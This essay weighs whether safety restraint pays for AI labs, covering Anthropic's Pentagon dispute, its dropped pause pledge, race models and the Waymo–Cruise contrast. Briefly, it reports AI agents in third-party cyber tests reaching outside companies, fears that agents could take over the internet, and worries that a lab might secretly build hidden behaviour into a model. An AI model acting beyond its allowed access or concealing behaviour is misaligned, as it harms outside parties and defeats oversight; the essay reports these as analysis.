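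A lab has the least incentive to contain its agents when the test takes place on someone else's machines. Anthropic's cybersecurity tests ran on infrastructure with no access to its sensitive systems or customer data. This protected Anthropic from its own models but did not protect the companies the models reached over the internet. Anthropic says its security push in the spring missed evaluations, and "third-party evaluations above all". One would expect this gap from a lab that protects its own assets first, though it could also have been a simple oversight. It was only after the incidents that Anthropic asked every organisation testing its less restricted models to verify that the test was sealed, state which targets were allowed and monitor the model as it worked.

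## Anthropic's refusal of Pentagon terms

In 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The US government responded by trying to cut the company off from federal agencies and defence contractors. Under the coordination argument, a careful lab should lose business to less careful rivals. Rivals did take over the Pentagon's work, but that work was a tiny part of Anthropic's sales. The larger threat to Anthropic was that the government could use the law against it as well as stop buying from it.

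### The demand and the ultimatum

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), written by Judge Rita Lin, sets out the history. American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Anthropic later gave them a version with looser rules, which they could use to analyse foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations. The terms always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits existed only in the contract, because Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts or switch the model off.

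In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn it told the company to remove every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on autonomous killing and surveillance. Amodei argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

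Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said the Pentagon had many other vendors who had never raised them. He said he would designate Anthropic a *supply-chain risk* if it did not accept the terms by 5 pm on 27 February. That label lets the Pentagon exclude suppliers whose products might be open to sabotage. He said he might instead invoke the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions.

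Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to defence. He signed the formal designation on 3 March. On 4 March Emil Michael, the under secretary who had written the memo justifying the designation, told Amodei by email that the two sides were "very close" to agreeing a contract.

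### Two courts, two answers

The Pentagon had relied on two laws, so Anthropic filed two cases on 9 March. In the California case, Judge Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March and ruled on 27 August that they were illegal retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque, and its remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic.

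The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, was more receptive to that argument. On 8 April it declined to pause the second designation. According to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with military supplies during a conflict. On 25 September they ruled two to one for the Pentagon, with Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissenting. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it performing military tasks (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

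Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in late November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant the request, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Meanwhile, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own work under one law, but Lin has struck down the designation the Pentagon made under the other.

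The judges disagreed about whether the punishment was legal, but they agreed that Anthropic's refusal had started the dispute. Even the order denying Anthropic a pause, reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), traces the designation to that refusal. The refusal therefore counts as a safety decision that Anthropic was punished for, whichever court is right.

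### Who took the work

OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of the break between Anthropic and the Pentagon. In a leaked memo to his staff, Amodei dismissed the "safety layer" that OpenAI and the Pentagon had reportedly agreed on as "safety theater". In January, Hegseth had instructed officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services.

By September the Pentagon had moved about 90% of its classified AI work to other suppliers, Michael told reporters. He mentioned OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He said troops using Maven, a system for analysing intelligence, much preferred the newer ChatGPT to Claude and found Grok faster than both. Google also gained work, according to a Korean news report (정, 2026, *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*).

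BBC News Mundo's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026) reported in early October that the Pentagon had stopped using Claude, later than planned because so many systems contained it. Stan (2026), in *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*, quotes Sankar, the technology chief of Palantir, which runs Maven, as saying that the change had no operational impact. Sankar and Michael both had reasons to describe the change as a success.

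Anthropic might have lost some of this work anyway. Michael told reporters that relying on a single model had been a mistake regardless of the dispute, because the leading lab changes often. If he meant it, Anthropic would have remained a Pentagon supplier by accepting the terms, but not the only one.

### What the refusal cost

| Business at risk | Size | How long the effect lasted |
|---|---|---|
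| Pentagon agreement | Up to $200 million over two years | Use ended by October 2026, about nine months before the agreement was due to expire |
| Civilian agencies | At least eight ordered an end to their use of Claude | From 27 February until Lin's injunction on 26 March, though agencies could still choose other suppliers |
| Defence contractors | Anthropic feared losing 50–100% of this revenue | The ban on unrelated business lasted a month, but the bar on Pentagon work continues |
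| Other business customers | More than 100 asked about the risk of dealing with Anthropic | Mostly March, though Anthropic still warned of lost sales in October |

The Pentagon agreement's full $200 million was worth roughly one day's sales to Anthropic, whose revenue averaged about $185 million a day in the third quarter. If the Pentagon had spent the money evenly, the last nine months would have brought in $75 million, or about $11 million of profit at the company's 15% margin. The actual loss may differ. According to Clearinghouse's summary, the Pentagon cancelled its contracts after the designation, but government lawyers told Lin that Anthropic's federal contracts had not yet ended.

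The ban on contractors was much more dangerous. Anthropic told the court that the full set of measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". If that meant $3 billion, the lost profit would be $450 million, about 40 times the profit on the rest of the Pentagon agreement. Anthropic had an incentive to emphasise its losses because it was asking a judge for protection, but some customers did leave. One partner that paid Anthropic millions of dollars a year switched to a rival's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

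Most of the feared loss did not appear in Anthropic's accounts. Revenue more than doubled in the second quarter, and the government argued that the company's rising valuation showed it had not suffered. Lin replied that her injunction had held off the damage. Both could be right, since rapid growth would have hidden a moderate loss and the injunction prevented a severe one.

Anthropic's legal costs are probably minor, since even a $50 million bill would have been less than two days of third-quarter profit. The dispute may do more damage by making buyers hesitate. Nolan reports that Anthropic's prospectus warns of "significant reputational harm" however the cases end, and of customers delaying purchases or demanding extra protection in their contracts. The prospectus also warns that the company's positions on safety could bring "disproportionate regulatory action". By October, Anthropic was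 telling investors to treat political retaliation as a continuing business risk.

### What it gained

Some consumers may have chosen Claude because they admired the refusal. To replace the Pentagon's maximum spending of $100 million a year, Anthropic would need about 417,000 extra subscribers paying $20 a month for a full year. A burst of downloads would not be enough unless people subscribed and stayed, and Anthropic's revenue figures cannot show how many did so because of the refusal.

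Support from researchers is easier to document. In the California case, 38 employees of major AI companies warned that the government's measures would discourage experts from debating the risks of AI. Employees of OpenAI and Google, in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic in Washington on 13 March and another version on 22 April. Their employers were gaining Pentagon work that Anthropic was losing. The briefs may have helped Anthropic's reputation among people it wants to hire, but they don't show that anyone changed jobs or that Anthropic's staff stayed longer.

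Anthropic recovered some of its standing with the government because of what its models could do. It announced Mythos on 7 April, less than six weeks after Trump's order, and senior White House officials met Amodei ten days later to discuss working together on it. According to news reports at the time, the National Security Agency and NASA had begun deploying the model. A lab with a weaker product might have waited much longer for that meeting.

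### The June export-control order

The government intervened again on 12 June with an export-control order. In a statement that Thompson quotes, Anthropic says the order barred all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its two most advanced models. To comply, Anthropic had to switch both off for every customer, and it restored them on 1 July. The order interrupted service for far more customers than the Pentagon's designation had.

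No direct evidence links the order to the earlier dispute. Thompson notes that the warning about Fable 5's filters apparently came from Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power, so had little reason to want the company punished. The government also asked OpenAI to limit the first release of GPT-5.6, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), even though OpenAI was on good terms with the Pentagon.

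There are still grounds to suspect that officials who already distrusted Anthropic were quicker to issue an order than to ask for a fix. The letter gave no details of the security concern, and Anthropic argued that the weakness was narrow. White House officials suggested that the company's leaders were not taking legitimate security concerns seriously. But Thompson considers the conflict inevitable because each new model is more powerful, and a later one would justify drastic action even if this one did not.

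### Who should decide on lawful uses

The government's best argument is about accountability, since voters can remove the officials who decide how the military operates but not the head of an AI company. The America First Policy Institute, which filed the only outside brief supporting the government in Washington, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. It objects to a supplier becoming embedded in military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations".

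Michael stated in the California case that Anthropic's leaders told him the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the limits. This would be impractical during an attack, when a commander can't sensibly wait for a supplier's permission.

Thompson argues that the sense of mission that makes Anthropic compete hard also gives it licence to challenge the government. On this view, a safety rule extends the company's power, because once the military depends on a model, the company that writes the model's terms of use has some control over what the military can do, and Anthropic's good intentions do not make that control more democratic.

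These are good reasons for the Pentagon to buy from someone else, but much weaker reasons for stopping a contractor from using Claude in work unrelated to defence. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another company, and Lin's ruling leaves it free to choose its supplier.

The Pentagon's objection to Anthropic extends beyond contract terms to trust. At the hearing in May, Katsas and Judge Neomi Rao stressed how unpredictable AI models are, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Government lawyers told Lin that, whatever the contract said, a supplier with moral objections might secretly build them into its next model, and the buyer might not notice. She concluded that Anthropic could not have escaped punishment just by accepting the terms on 27 February. If so, a reputation for principles can make a lab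 look like a risky supplier, even though it might reassure a bank.

### A penalty from the buyer

The Pentagon could take away its own business and also try to stop thousands of other companies from dealing with Anthropic, whereas a competitor can take only the business that customers are willing to move. In the break-even test, that power adds an expected penalty to the cost of a safeguard. Under the $3 billion estimate, a 10% chance that the full ban stays in force for a year would reduce Anthropic's expected profit by $45 million, about four times what it stood to earn from the rest of the Pentagon agreement. The calculation therefore depends more on the courts' willingness to block such a ban than on the contract.

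The punishment also gives other labs a reason not to copy Anthropic, the reverse of a race to the top. CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, argues in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the September ruling widens what counts as a supply-chain risk and leaves contractors less certain of their position. Anthropic similarly argues in its request for a rehearing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

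The refusal also protected outsiders less than it would have if Anthropic had been the only possible supplier. It kept Claude out of two uses, but the Pentagon could ask other labs for models without the same limits. A joint refusal by the leading labs would have removed the alternatives Hegseth mentioned to Amodei, but he could still have tried to use the Defense Production Act against all of them, as he had threatened to do with Anthropic.

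## Slowing down alone

Anthropic lost a customer when it refused the Pentagon's terms, but the refusal did not slow its research. Slowing down is much harder to justify as a business decision. A lab that pauses falls behind its rivals, and if one of them then causes a catastrophe, the lab that paused suffers along with everyone else.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic finished training its first Claude in the summer of 2022 but held it back, saying it wanted to do more safety testing and avoid setting off a race. The race began anyway when OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. Claude reached the public in March 2023. The wait may have postponed the race by a few months, and it left OpenAI free to make ChatGPT the best-known chatbot in the world. Nobody knows how much business Anthropic lost, since an early Claude might have attracted far less attention than ChatGPT did.

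Later in 2023 Anthropic adopted its first responsible scaling policy, which defined levels of model capability and the safeguards each level required. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

Anthropic dropped that promise on 24 February 2026. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time it made little sense to make "unilateral commitments ... if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*. The new policy commits the company to match or surpass competitors' safety efforts. A board member wrote that the policy allows more flexible responses than tying the company "to the mast", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

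The company also argued that pausing alone could make the world less safe, because "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (Shapero (2026), in *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). This argument is stronger than Kaplan's because it would apply even to a lab that didn't care about profit. But it assumes that rivals would not slow down in response and that Anthropic's presence at the frontier makes AI safer. It is also convenient for a company that wants to keep going. A promise to pause matters most when rivals are moving fast, and Anthropic decided it could not keep its promise under those conditions.

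On the same day, Hegseth met Amodei and gave him an ultimatum on military uses of Claude. Anthropic kept its limits on one customer's use of its models but gave up a promise that could have made it fall behind other frontier labs.

By June Anthropic was discussing a slowdown again, but only a joint one. Quartz (2026) reports that the company argued a pause by a single lab would merely change who leads. It said a credible slowdown would need several leading labs in different countries to stop under the same conditions and check that the others had stopped. It expected labs to be tempted to cheat, because training runs are "far easier to conceal than missile silos" and whoever continued in secret could take the lead.

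### What Anthropic does alone

In September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called for the whole industry to slow down. He was worried about *recursive self-improvement*, the use of AI models to build better ones, which he said had drastically sped up progress since the summer. He was also alarmed by the break-in at Hugging Face, and feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents with similar faults might be able to take over the entire internet.

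In 2023, when others called for a pause, Amodei thought there was little to do with the extra time, because models were too weak to show how a dangerous model would behave. He now thinks researchers can learn so much from current models that an extra year or two of research could greatly reduce the risk.

Amodei's plan begins with *embedded evaluators*, outside experts who get roughly the same access as employees and check whether a lab keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for anyone else. The rest needs other parties. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and their governments would seek an understanding with authoritarian ones. Amodei warns that some agreements among companies are legally difficult and would need government support.

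In his November essay, Amodei proposed legislation along these lines and announced two delays that Anthropic was adopting on its own. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026) gives the details.

| Measure | Who has to act | Cost in speed |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Anthropic, which agreed to an assessment by METR in October | Almost none |
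| A 14-day wait before a new frontier model helps improve later ones | Anthropic, as an experiment | Small |
| Starting to train the next model in January instead of November | Anthropic | At least six weeks on that model |
| A wait of 60 to 90 days | All frontier labs, under a law | Moderate, but shared |
| Limits on the overall rate of progress | Labs and governments together | Potentially years, but shared |

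Outside evaluators are the easiest of these measures to justify commercially. In October, Anthropic announced employee-like access for six staff from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but cannot veto the reports. Six people cost very little compared with a frontier lab's other expenses, and their reports could give customers independent evidence of safety that a careless lab would struggle to match.

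Amodei thinks steps like this spread through recruitment. When new employees say that a responsible practice brought them to Anthropic, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few candidates tell them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the idea but worries that candidates may praise a practice mainly to get hired, which would mislead the other companies about its value. Recruitment is much better suited to spreading evaluators than delays, because a rival can copy an evaluation scheme without slowing down but would lose the lead it has just gained if it copied a delay.

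### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip company Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, by the economist Li Gan of Texas A&M University, describes the accord's four layers of control. Each company is to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, have an internal team make sure the controls work, bring in an independent auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee the results.

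Less than a month after Amodei's essay, Anthropic's main American rivals agreed in the Accord to part of what Anthropic had promised alone. The Accord is voluntary, has no penalties and doesn't require companies to publish the audit results. The signatories agreed to safety measures that slow them down little, but not to a limit on how fast they develop AI, which would slow them down a lot.

Even discussing speed with rivals could cause legal trouble. The companies plan to meet regularly to set safety standards, and Gan notes that this may raise antitrust concerns. An agreement to develop products more slowly would be even harder to defend, since competition law is normally meant to prevent such deals between rivals.

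### The price of a short delay

Anthropic's own delays are short, so they may cost little. Its new model will start training at least six weeks late, which Amodei called "very substantial" in a race where American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart (Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). If the delay cut Anthropic's third-quarter profit of roughly $28 million a day by a tenth for six weeks, it would cost about $118 million. Losing the lead would cost more, about $500 million if rivals took 5% of Anthropic's profit for a year.

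Anthropic's shares were up about 8% on the morning of the announcement. They had swung widely since the public offering, so the rise is poor evidence that investors approved of the delay. In any case, a loss of $118 million would be less than 0.01% of the company's market value.

The delay also benefited Anthropic, which moved staff to security and monitoring and found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. This work was largely meant to protect model weights, so part of the delay's cost should be counted as ordinary security spending.

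The 14-day wait sets the lab back by less than 14 days because research continues with the previous model. Suppose research goes 1.8 times as fast with the old model as it does without AI, and twice as fast with the new one. Fourteen days of work with the old model then achieves as much as 12.6 days with the new one, so the lab loses 1.4 days of progress per model.

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, estimated how much time these measures would gain. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, gives the group's median estimates for two milestones, the full automation of AI research and the automation of nearly all white-collar work.

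| Measure | Delay to automated AI research | Delay to automated white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, applied throughout the period of rapid progress | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60-to-90-day wait, applied to every model improvement from January 2027 | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

The group expects the six-week training delay to postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though it thinks this is a slight underestimate. Other research continues during the delay, so the training run can start with better methods. A lab could therefore lose weeks of sales from a new model while giving the public only a few extra days before those capabilities arrive.

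Lifland welcomes the waiting period as practice but thinks the risk will become very small only after many years of slowdown. The United States' lead over China is far shorter than that, so he thinks an international agreement is necessary and would pause AI research as soon as possible to help negotiate one. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, criticises the 14 days more harshly, comparing Anthropic to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who offers to slow from 90 kilometres an hour to 85.

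### A race between three labs

Gan's November 2026 paper also contains a mathematical model of the race. Each lab divides its computing power among serving customers, research that makes its models more capable, and safety research. The race starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Safety research builds up knowledge that makes every later model less dangerous. A slower lab therefore reaches each level of capability better prepared, but it also spends longer at that level, which is itself dangerous.

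A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all of them. If there is none, each lab keeps a business worth *B*, and one of them also wins a prize Π, the value of commercial leadership. A lab's expected payoff is

> chance of no catastrophe × discount for waiting × (B + Π × chance of winning)

A lab's chance of winning depends on when it finishes relative to its rivals. Three labs that finish together each have a one-in-three chance, while a lab that finishes a year before two rivals who finish at the same time has a 55% chance.

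A racing lab accepts another month of delay only if the delay lowers total danger by at least

> N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

*N* is the number of labs and *r* is the monthly discount rate. κ measures how much an earlier finish improves a lab's odds, and π is the prize's share of the industry's total value. Gan measures danger as *cumulative hazard*, roughly the sum of the monthly chances of catastrophe. With three labs, a discount rate of 0.25%, a κ of 0.075 and a π of 0.5, the lab wants the hazard to fall by 0.0825 for each month it gives up, or about 8.3% a month.

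If a common rule made every lab devote the same share of its computing to capability research, slowing down would no longer change any lab's chance of winning, and the decision to delay would reflect the danger to all three labs. Another month of delay would then be worthwhile if it lowered the hazard by just 0.25%. Racing labs therefore reject many delays that would benefit all of them.

In the main scenario, racing labs put 50% of their computing into capability research, finish in 18 months and face a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under the shared rule that is best for the labs, that share falls to 0.06%, the race takes 69 months and the chance of catastrophe falls to 6%. Progress then continues only because total computing doubles every six months.

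A voluntary agreement would be fragile because a lab could gain by secretly breaking it. Under the payoff formula, each lab's expected payoff is about 3.3 times as high under the common rule as in the race. But if one lab secretly went back to 50% while the others kept to the rule, its payoff would rise by roughly another 40%.

If safety audits like those in the Accord led every lab to raise the share of its computing used for safety from 5% to 25%, racing labs would respond by putting all their remaining computing into capability research, and the chance of catastrophe would fall only to about 54%. Adding a common speed limit would lower it to 4.1%.

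All these figures depend on assumptions. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. He chose κ so that racing labs would put exactly half of their computing power into capability research. If the danger at full speed is 25% instead, the common rule lowers it to 3.8%, a much smaller gain. If the prize makes up a quarter of the industry's value instead of half and κ stays the same, labs race less hard and the chance of catastrophe is about 49% even without a rule.

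The model's least certain input is the value of safety research. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, notes that nobody has measured how much protection a month of it provides. If it provided none, slowing down would only prolong the time spent with dangerous models, and even the common rule would not slow the labs. The model is therefore more useful for comparing one lab's restraint with everyone's than for predicting either.

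### What one lab's restraint achieves

Gan calculates what happens if one lab slows down and the other two respond in their own interest. The last two columns of the table below come from putting his results back into the payoff formula, so they are approximate.

| Share of computing one lab puts into capability research | Chance of catastrophe if it acts alone | Chance if all three do the same | That lab's expected payoff | Each rival's expected payoff |
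|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (racing) | 75% | 75% | – | – |
| 10% | 68% | 52% | 1–2% lower | About 40% higher |
| 5% | 65% | 40% | About 4% lower | About 60% higher |
| 0.06% | 57% | 6% | About 21% lower | More than doubled |

A lab that slows down alone achieves between 27% and 30% of what the same restraint by every lab would achieve. Its rivals slow down a little in response. When the lab drops to 0.06%, they drop from 50% to 35% and finish about two months later than they would have, which leaves the careful lab with roughly a 1% chance of winning.

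Moderate restraint only slightly reduces a lab's expected payoff. A lab that cuts its capability research to 10% finishes almost ten months after its rivals, and its chance of winning falls from 33% to 19%. But the cut also lowers everyone's chance of catastrophe by seven percentage points, which makes it more likely that the winner receives a payoff at all. The two effects nearly cancel, so the lab gives up 1–2% of its expected payoff. If the danger were smaller and the prize just as attractive, the same restraint would reduce the lab's payoff more.

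Restraint still fails the break-even test in every row, and rivals gain the most. A lab whose managers care about the public, or a public benefit corporation such as Anthropic, might accept a loss of 1–2%, but few boards would accept a 99% chance of losing the race.

The model may overestimate what a lab loses by slowing down alone, because labs in it earn nothing from serving customers. In reality, a lab that did less research could sell some of the computing it saved. Gan (2026) reports in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* that at least 73% of one frontier lab's compute spending in 2026 went to uses other than serving paying customers, and cites Anthropic's statement that demand for its computing has historically exceeded its supply. However, Anthropic's customers mostly buy the newest models, so selling more access to an older model might not make up for releasing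 its successor late.

### Why other models are more hopeful

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, also study firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. They find that more competitors make the race more dangerous, and that with enough of them, firms keep racing even when they expect winning to leave them worse off. A firm that drops out can still be destroyed in a catastrophe that another firm causes, so it may as well try to win. But they also find that one firm can slow its rivals by credibly committing to move more cautiously. This can leave every firm better off, according to UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three researchers work.

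Gan's formulas help to explain why the answers differ. When one lab slows slightly, its rivals become more likely to win. They then have more to lose in a catastrophe, which is a reason to slow down, but a bit of extra speed may also improve their chances by more than before, which is a reason to hurry. In his model they slow down only if

> Π / B > N × (N − 2)

With two labs, any prize is enough to make the rival slow down. With three, the prize must be worth more than three times the business each lab keeps regardless, and with four, more than eight times. Gan's main scenario has three labs and a prize worth exactly three times that business, so a small slowdown by one lab has no effect on the others, but a large one does.

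Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, drop the assumption that labs choose one speed and keep it. Their two firms can speed up, slow down or stop at any time, and each can see what the other is doing. Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate, and a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible only when the leading firm's capability is ahead of it. If both firms pace themselves to stay level with safety, they face no risk but give up some growth in profits. They are better off pacing together than racing together when

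> effective risk from racing ≥ (1 − g) × growth in profits when both race

Here *g* is the speed of safety progress as a fraction of the firms' top speed. Suppose racing raises both firms' profits by 20% a year and safety advances at half the firms' top speed. Pacing then gives up 10 percentage points of growth a year, which is worthwhile if racing carries a risk equivalent to about 10% a year or more.

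Each firm also has to believe that the other will hold back. Fudenberg and Koh find that when the risk is low, racing is the only equilibrium, meaning the only pattern in which neither firm would gain by changing its own behavior. At intermediate levels of risk, racing and pacing are both equilibria, so firms will race if they expect each other to. When the risk is high, pacing is the only equilibrium. A firm with a lead then does best to stop at some point and wait for safety or its rival to catch up, even without an agreement or law.

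This result is somewhat hopeful for a lone lab, but it depends on rivals seeing each other's progress. Labs use new models internally before releasing them, and Fudenberg and Koh show that a longer period of internal use makes pacing harder to sustain, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival notices and responds.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) assumes the opposite extreme, in which the first to build very capable AI gains decisive military and economic dominance and everyone else loses everything. Under that assumption, the risk of a catastrophe that would hit all the racers equally gives none of them a reason to slow down. The assumption fits rival governments better than rival labs, because companies that lose a race for customers usually keep some business.

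Much of the disagreement therefore depends on how many serious competitors there are, what the losers keep, and whether anyone can see and believe a promise to slow down. Anthropic's record is weakest on the last of these. After about two and a half years, it abandoned its most important promise to pause, so its rivals have little reason to rely on the next one. Besides finding faults, embedded evaluators could help with this, because outsiders with access to unreleased models can confirm that a lab is keeping its word. But rivals would have to give evaluators similar access to reassure Anthropic.

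### How people behave in a mock race

Real managers may not calculate like the firms in these models. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han had 338 people play a simplified race in pairs. In each round, players chose either safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. Each unsafe choice raised the player's own risk of a setback if they won or tied. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which it had a 20% chance of ending each round.

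The researchers had predicted that players would act more safely when the maximum risk of a setback was 90% instead of 60%, but they found no significant difference. Players' appetite for risk, measured in a separate test, did not predict their choices either. The finding that players who were behind chose unsafe development more often came from a later, exploratory analysis. How strongly a player's position mattered depended on their choice in the previous round.

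The opponent's last move was the most reliable predictor of a player's choice. Players were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had done so, and more likely to switch to safe development after their opponent had played safe. This modestly supports the idea that one lab's restraint can encourage another's. The support is modest because a setback in the game hurt only the player who took the risk, whereas a catastrophe at one lab would hurt all of them.

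Being behind is a greater problem for the lab that slows down first. Its rivals may relax as they pull ahead, but the lab now has a reason to catch up. It will be tempted to drop its own restraint, as Anthropic did in February when Kaplan saw competitors advancing rapidly.

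## Waymo and Cruise

Robotaxis are a rare case in which a faster company and a slower one sold almost the same AI product in the same cities. Cruise, 80% owned by General Motors (GM), and Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, both carried passengers in driverless cars in San Francisco and Phoenix. Cruise lost its California permit in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, and GM gave up on robotaxis in December 2024. Waymo now operates in 15 American cities. The companies also differed in their age, their funding and how they dealt with regulators, so Waymo's caution may not explain why it outlasted Cruise.

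### The collision and what Cruise disclosed

On 2 October 2023 a human driver hit a woman in San Francisco and fled. The impact threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which Cruise says "unavoidably struck her". The car's software misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car pulled forward about 20 feet with the woman underneath instead of staying where it was. She survived, but Fortune (2024) calls the incident the most serious in Cruise's history.

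Cruise and GM hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate what happened next, and it wrote a 195-page report. Cruise's staff intended to play the full video at each meeting with regulators, but a poor connection prevented this in some meetings, and the company sent the video in the following weeks. Even when the video played in full, nobody from Cruise told regulators that the car was dragging the woman. The staff preferred to let the "video speak for itself", and two people familiar with the footage said the dragging was easy to miss, according to Insurance Journal's *GM's Cruise Owns Up to Robotaxi Mess* (2024). Cruise showed journalists an incomplete video because it was fixated on blaming the hit-and-run driver.

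SiliconANGLE's *No intentional deception found in Cruise’s handling of October accident* (2024) reports that Quinn Emanuel found no intentional deception but criticised Cruise's "passive, nontransparent approach". Cruise and GM were paying the firm. Cruise later faced a $500,000 fine for lying about the dragging, according to a headline accompanying AP's *GM to retreat from robotaxis* (2024).

By the end of October, regulators were alleging that Cruise had withheld important details. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permit on the day GM announced its quarterly earnings, Fortune (2024) reports, and the state's utilities commission, which also regulates robotaxis, suspended the permit it had issued. The Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission opened investigations, as the utilities commission and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration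 had already done (Smart Cities Dive). In January 2024 Cruise (2024) offered the utilities commission a settlement.

GM's executives insisted for more than a year that they were still committed to Cruise, as Mathews (2024) recounts. Cruise resumed some operations in 2024 and recalled about 1,200 vehicles over sudden braking. GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis on 10 December. According to Reuters' *GM to exit loss-making Cruise robotaxi business* (2024), GM had put more than $10 billion into Cruise since 2016, which is more than 20,000 times the amount of a $500,000 fine.

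### Waymo's slower start

Waymo began in 2009 as a Google project and opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. It added San Francisco in 2022, Los Angeles in 2023 and limited service in Austin in 2024. At its height in 2023, Cruise was already running in San Francisco, Austin, Houston and Phoenix, according to *GM will no longer fund Cruise’s robotaxi development* (Wessling, 2024).

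Before the Phoenix launch, Waymo did most of its driving with a trained operator behind the wheel. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) covers 6.1 million miles in the area, of which only about 65,000 were driverless. Waymo also simulated how some encounters would have ended and counted the simulated collisions alongside the real ones. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) explains that the company compares its expected collisions with those of a reasonably safe human driver, because outperforming people at their worst would be too low a standard. For each new city, Waymo tests first on a closed course and then on public roads in phases.

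Waymo has not published what this testing cost, but Cruise's accounts allow a rough estimate of the cost of an extra year of testing before launch. GM expected to save more than $1 billion a year by leaving the business, according to S&P Global's *General Motors plans to no longer fund Cruise’s robo-taxi development*. If running a robotaxi developer costs that much, the extra year costs about $1 billion, mostly for salaries, cars and software development that the company pays for whether or not it has passengers.

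### Counting crashes

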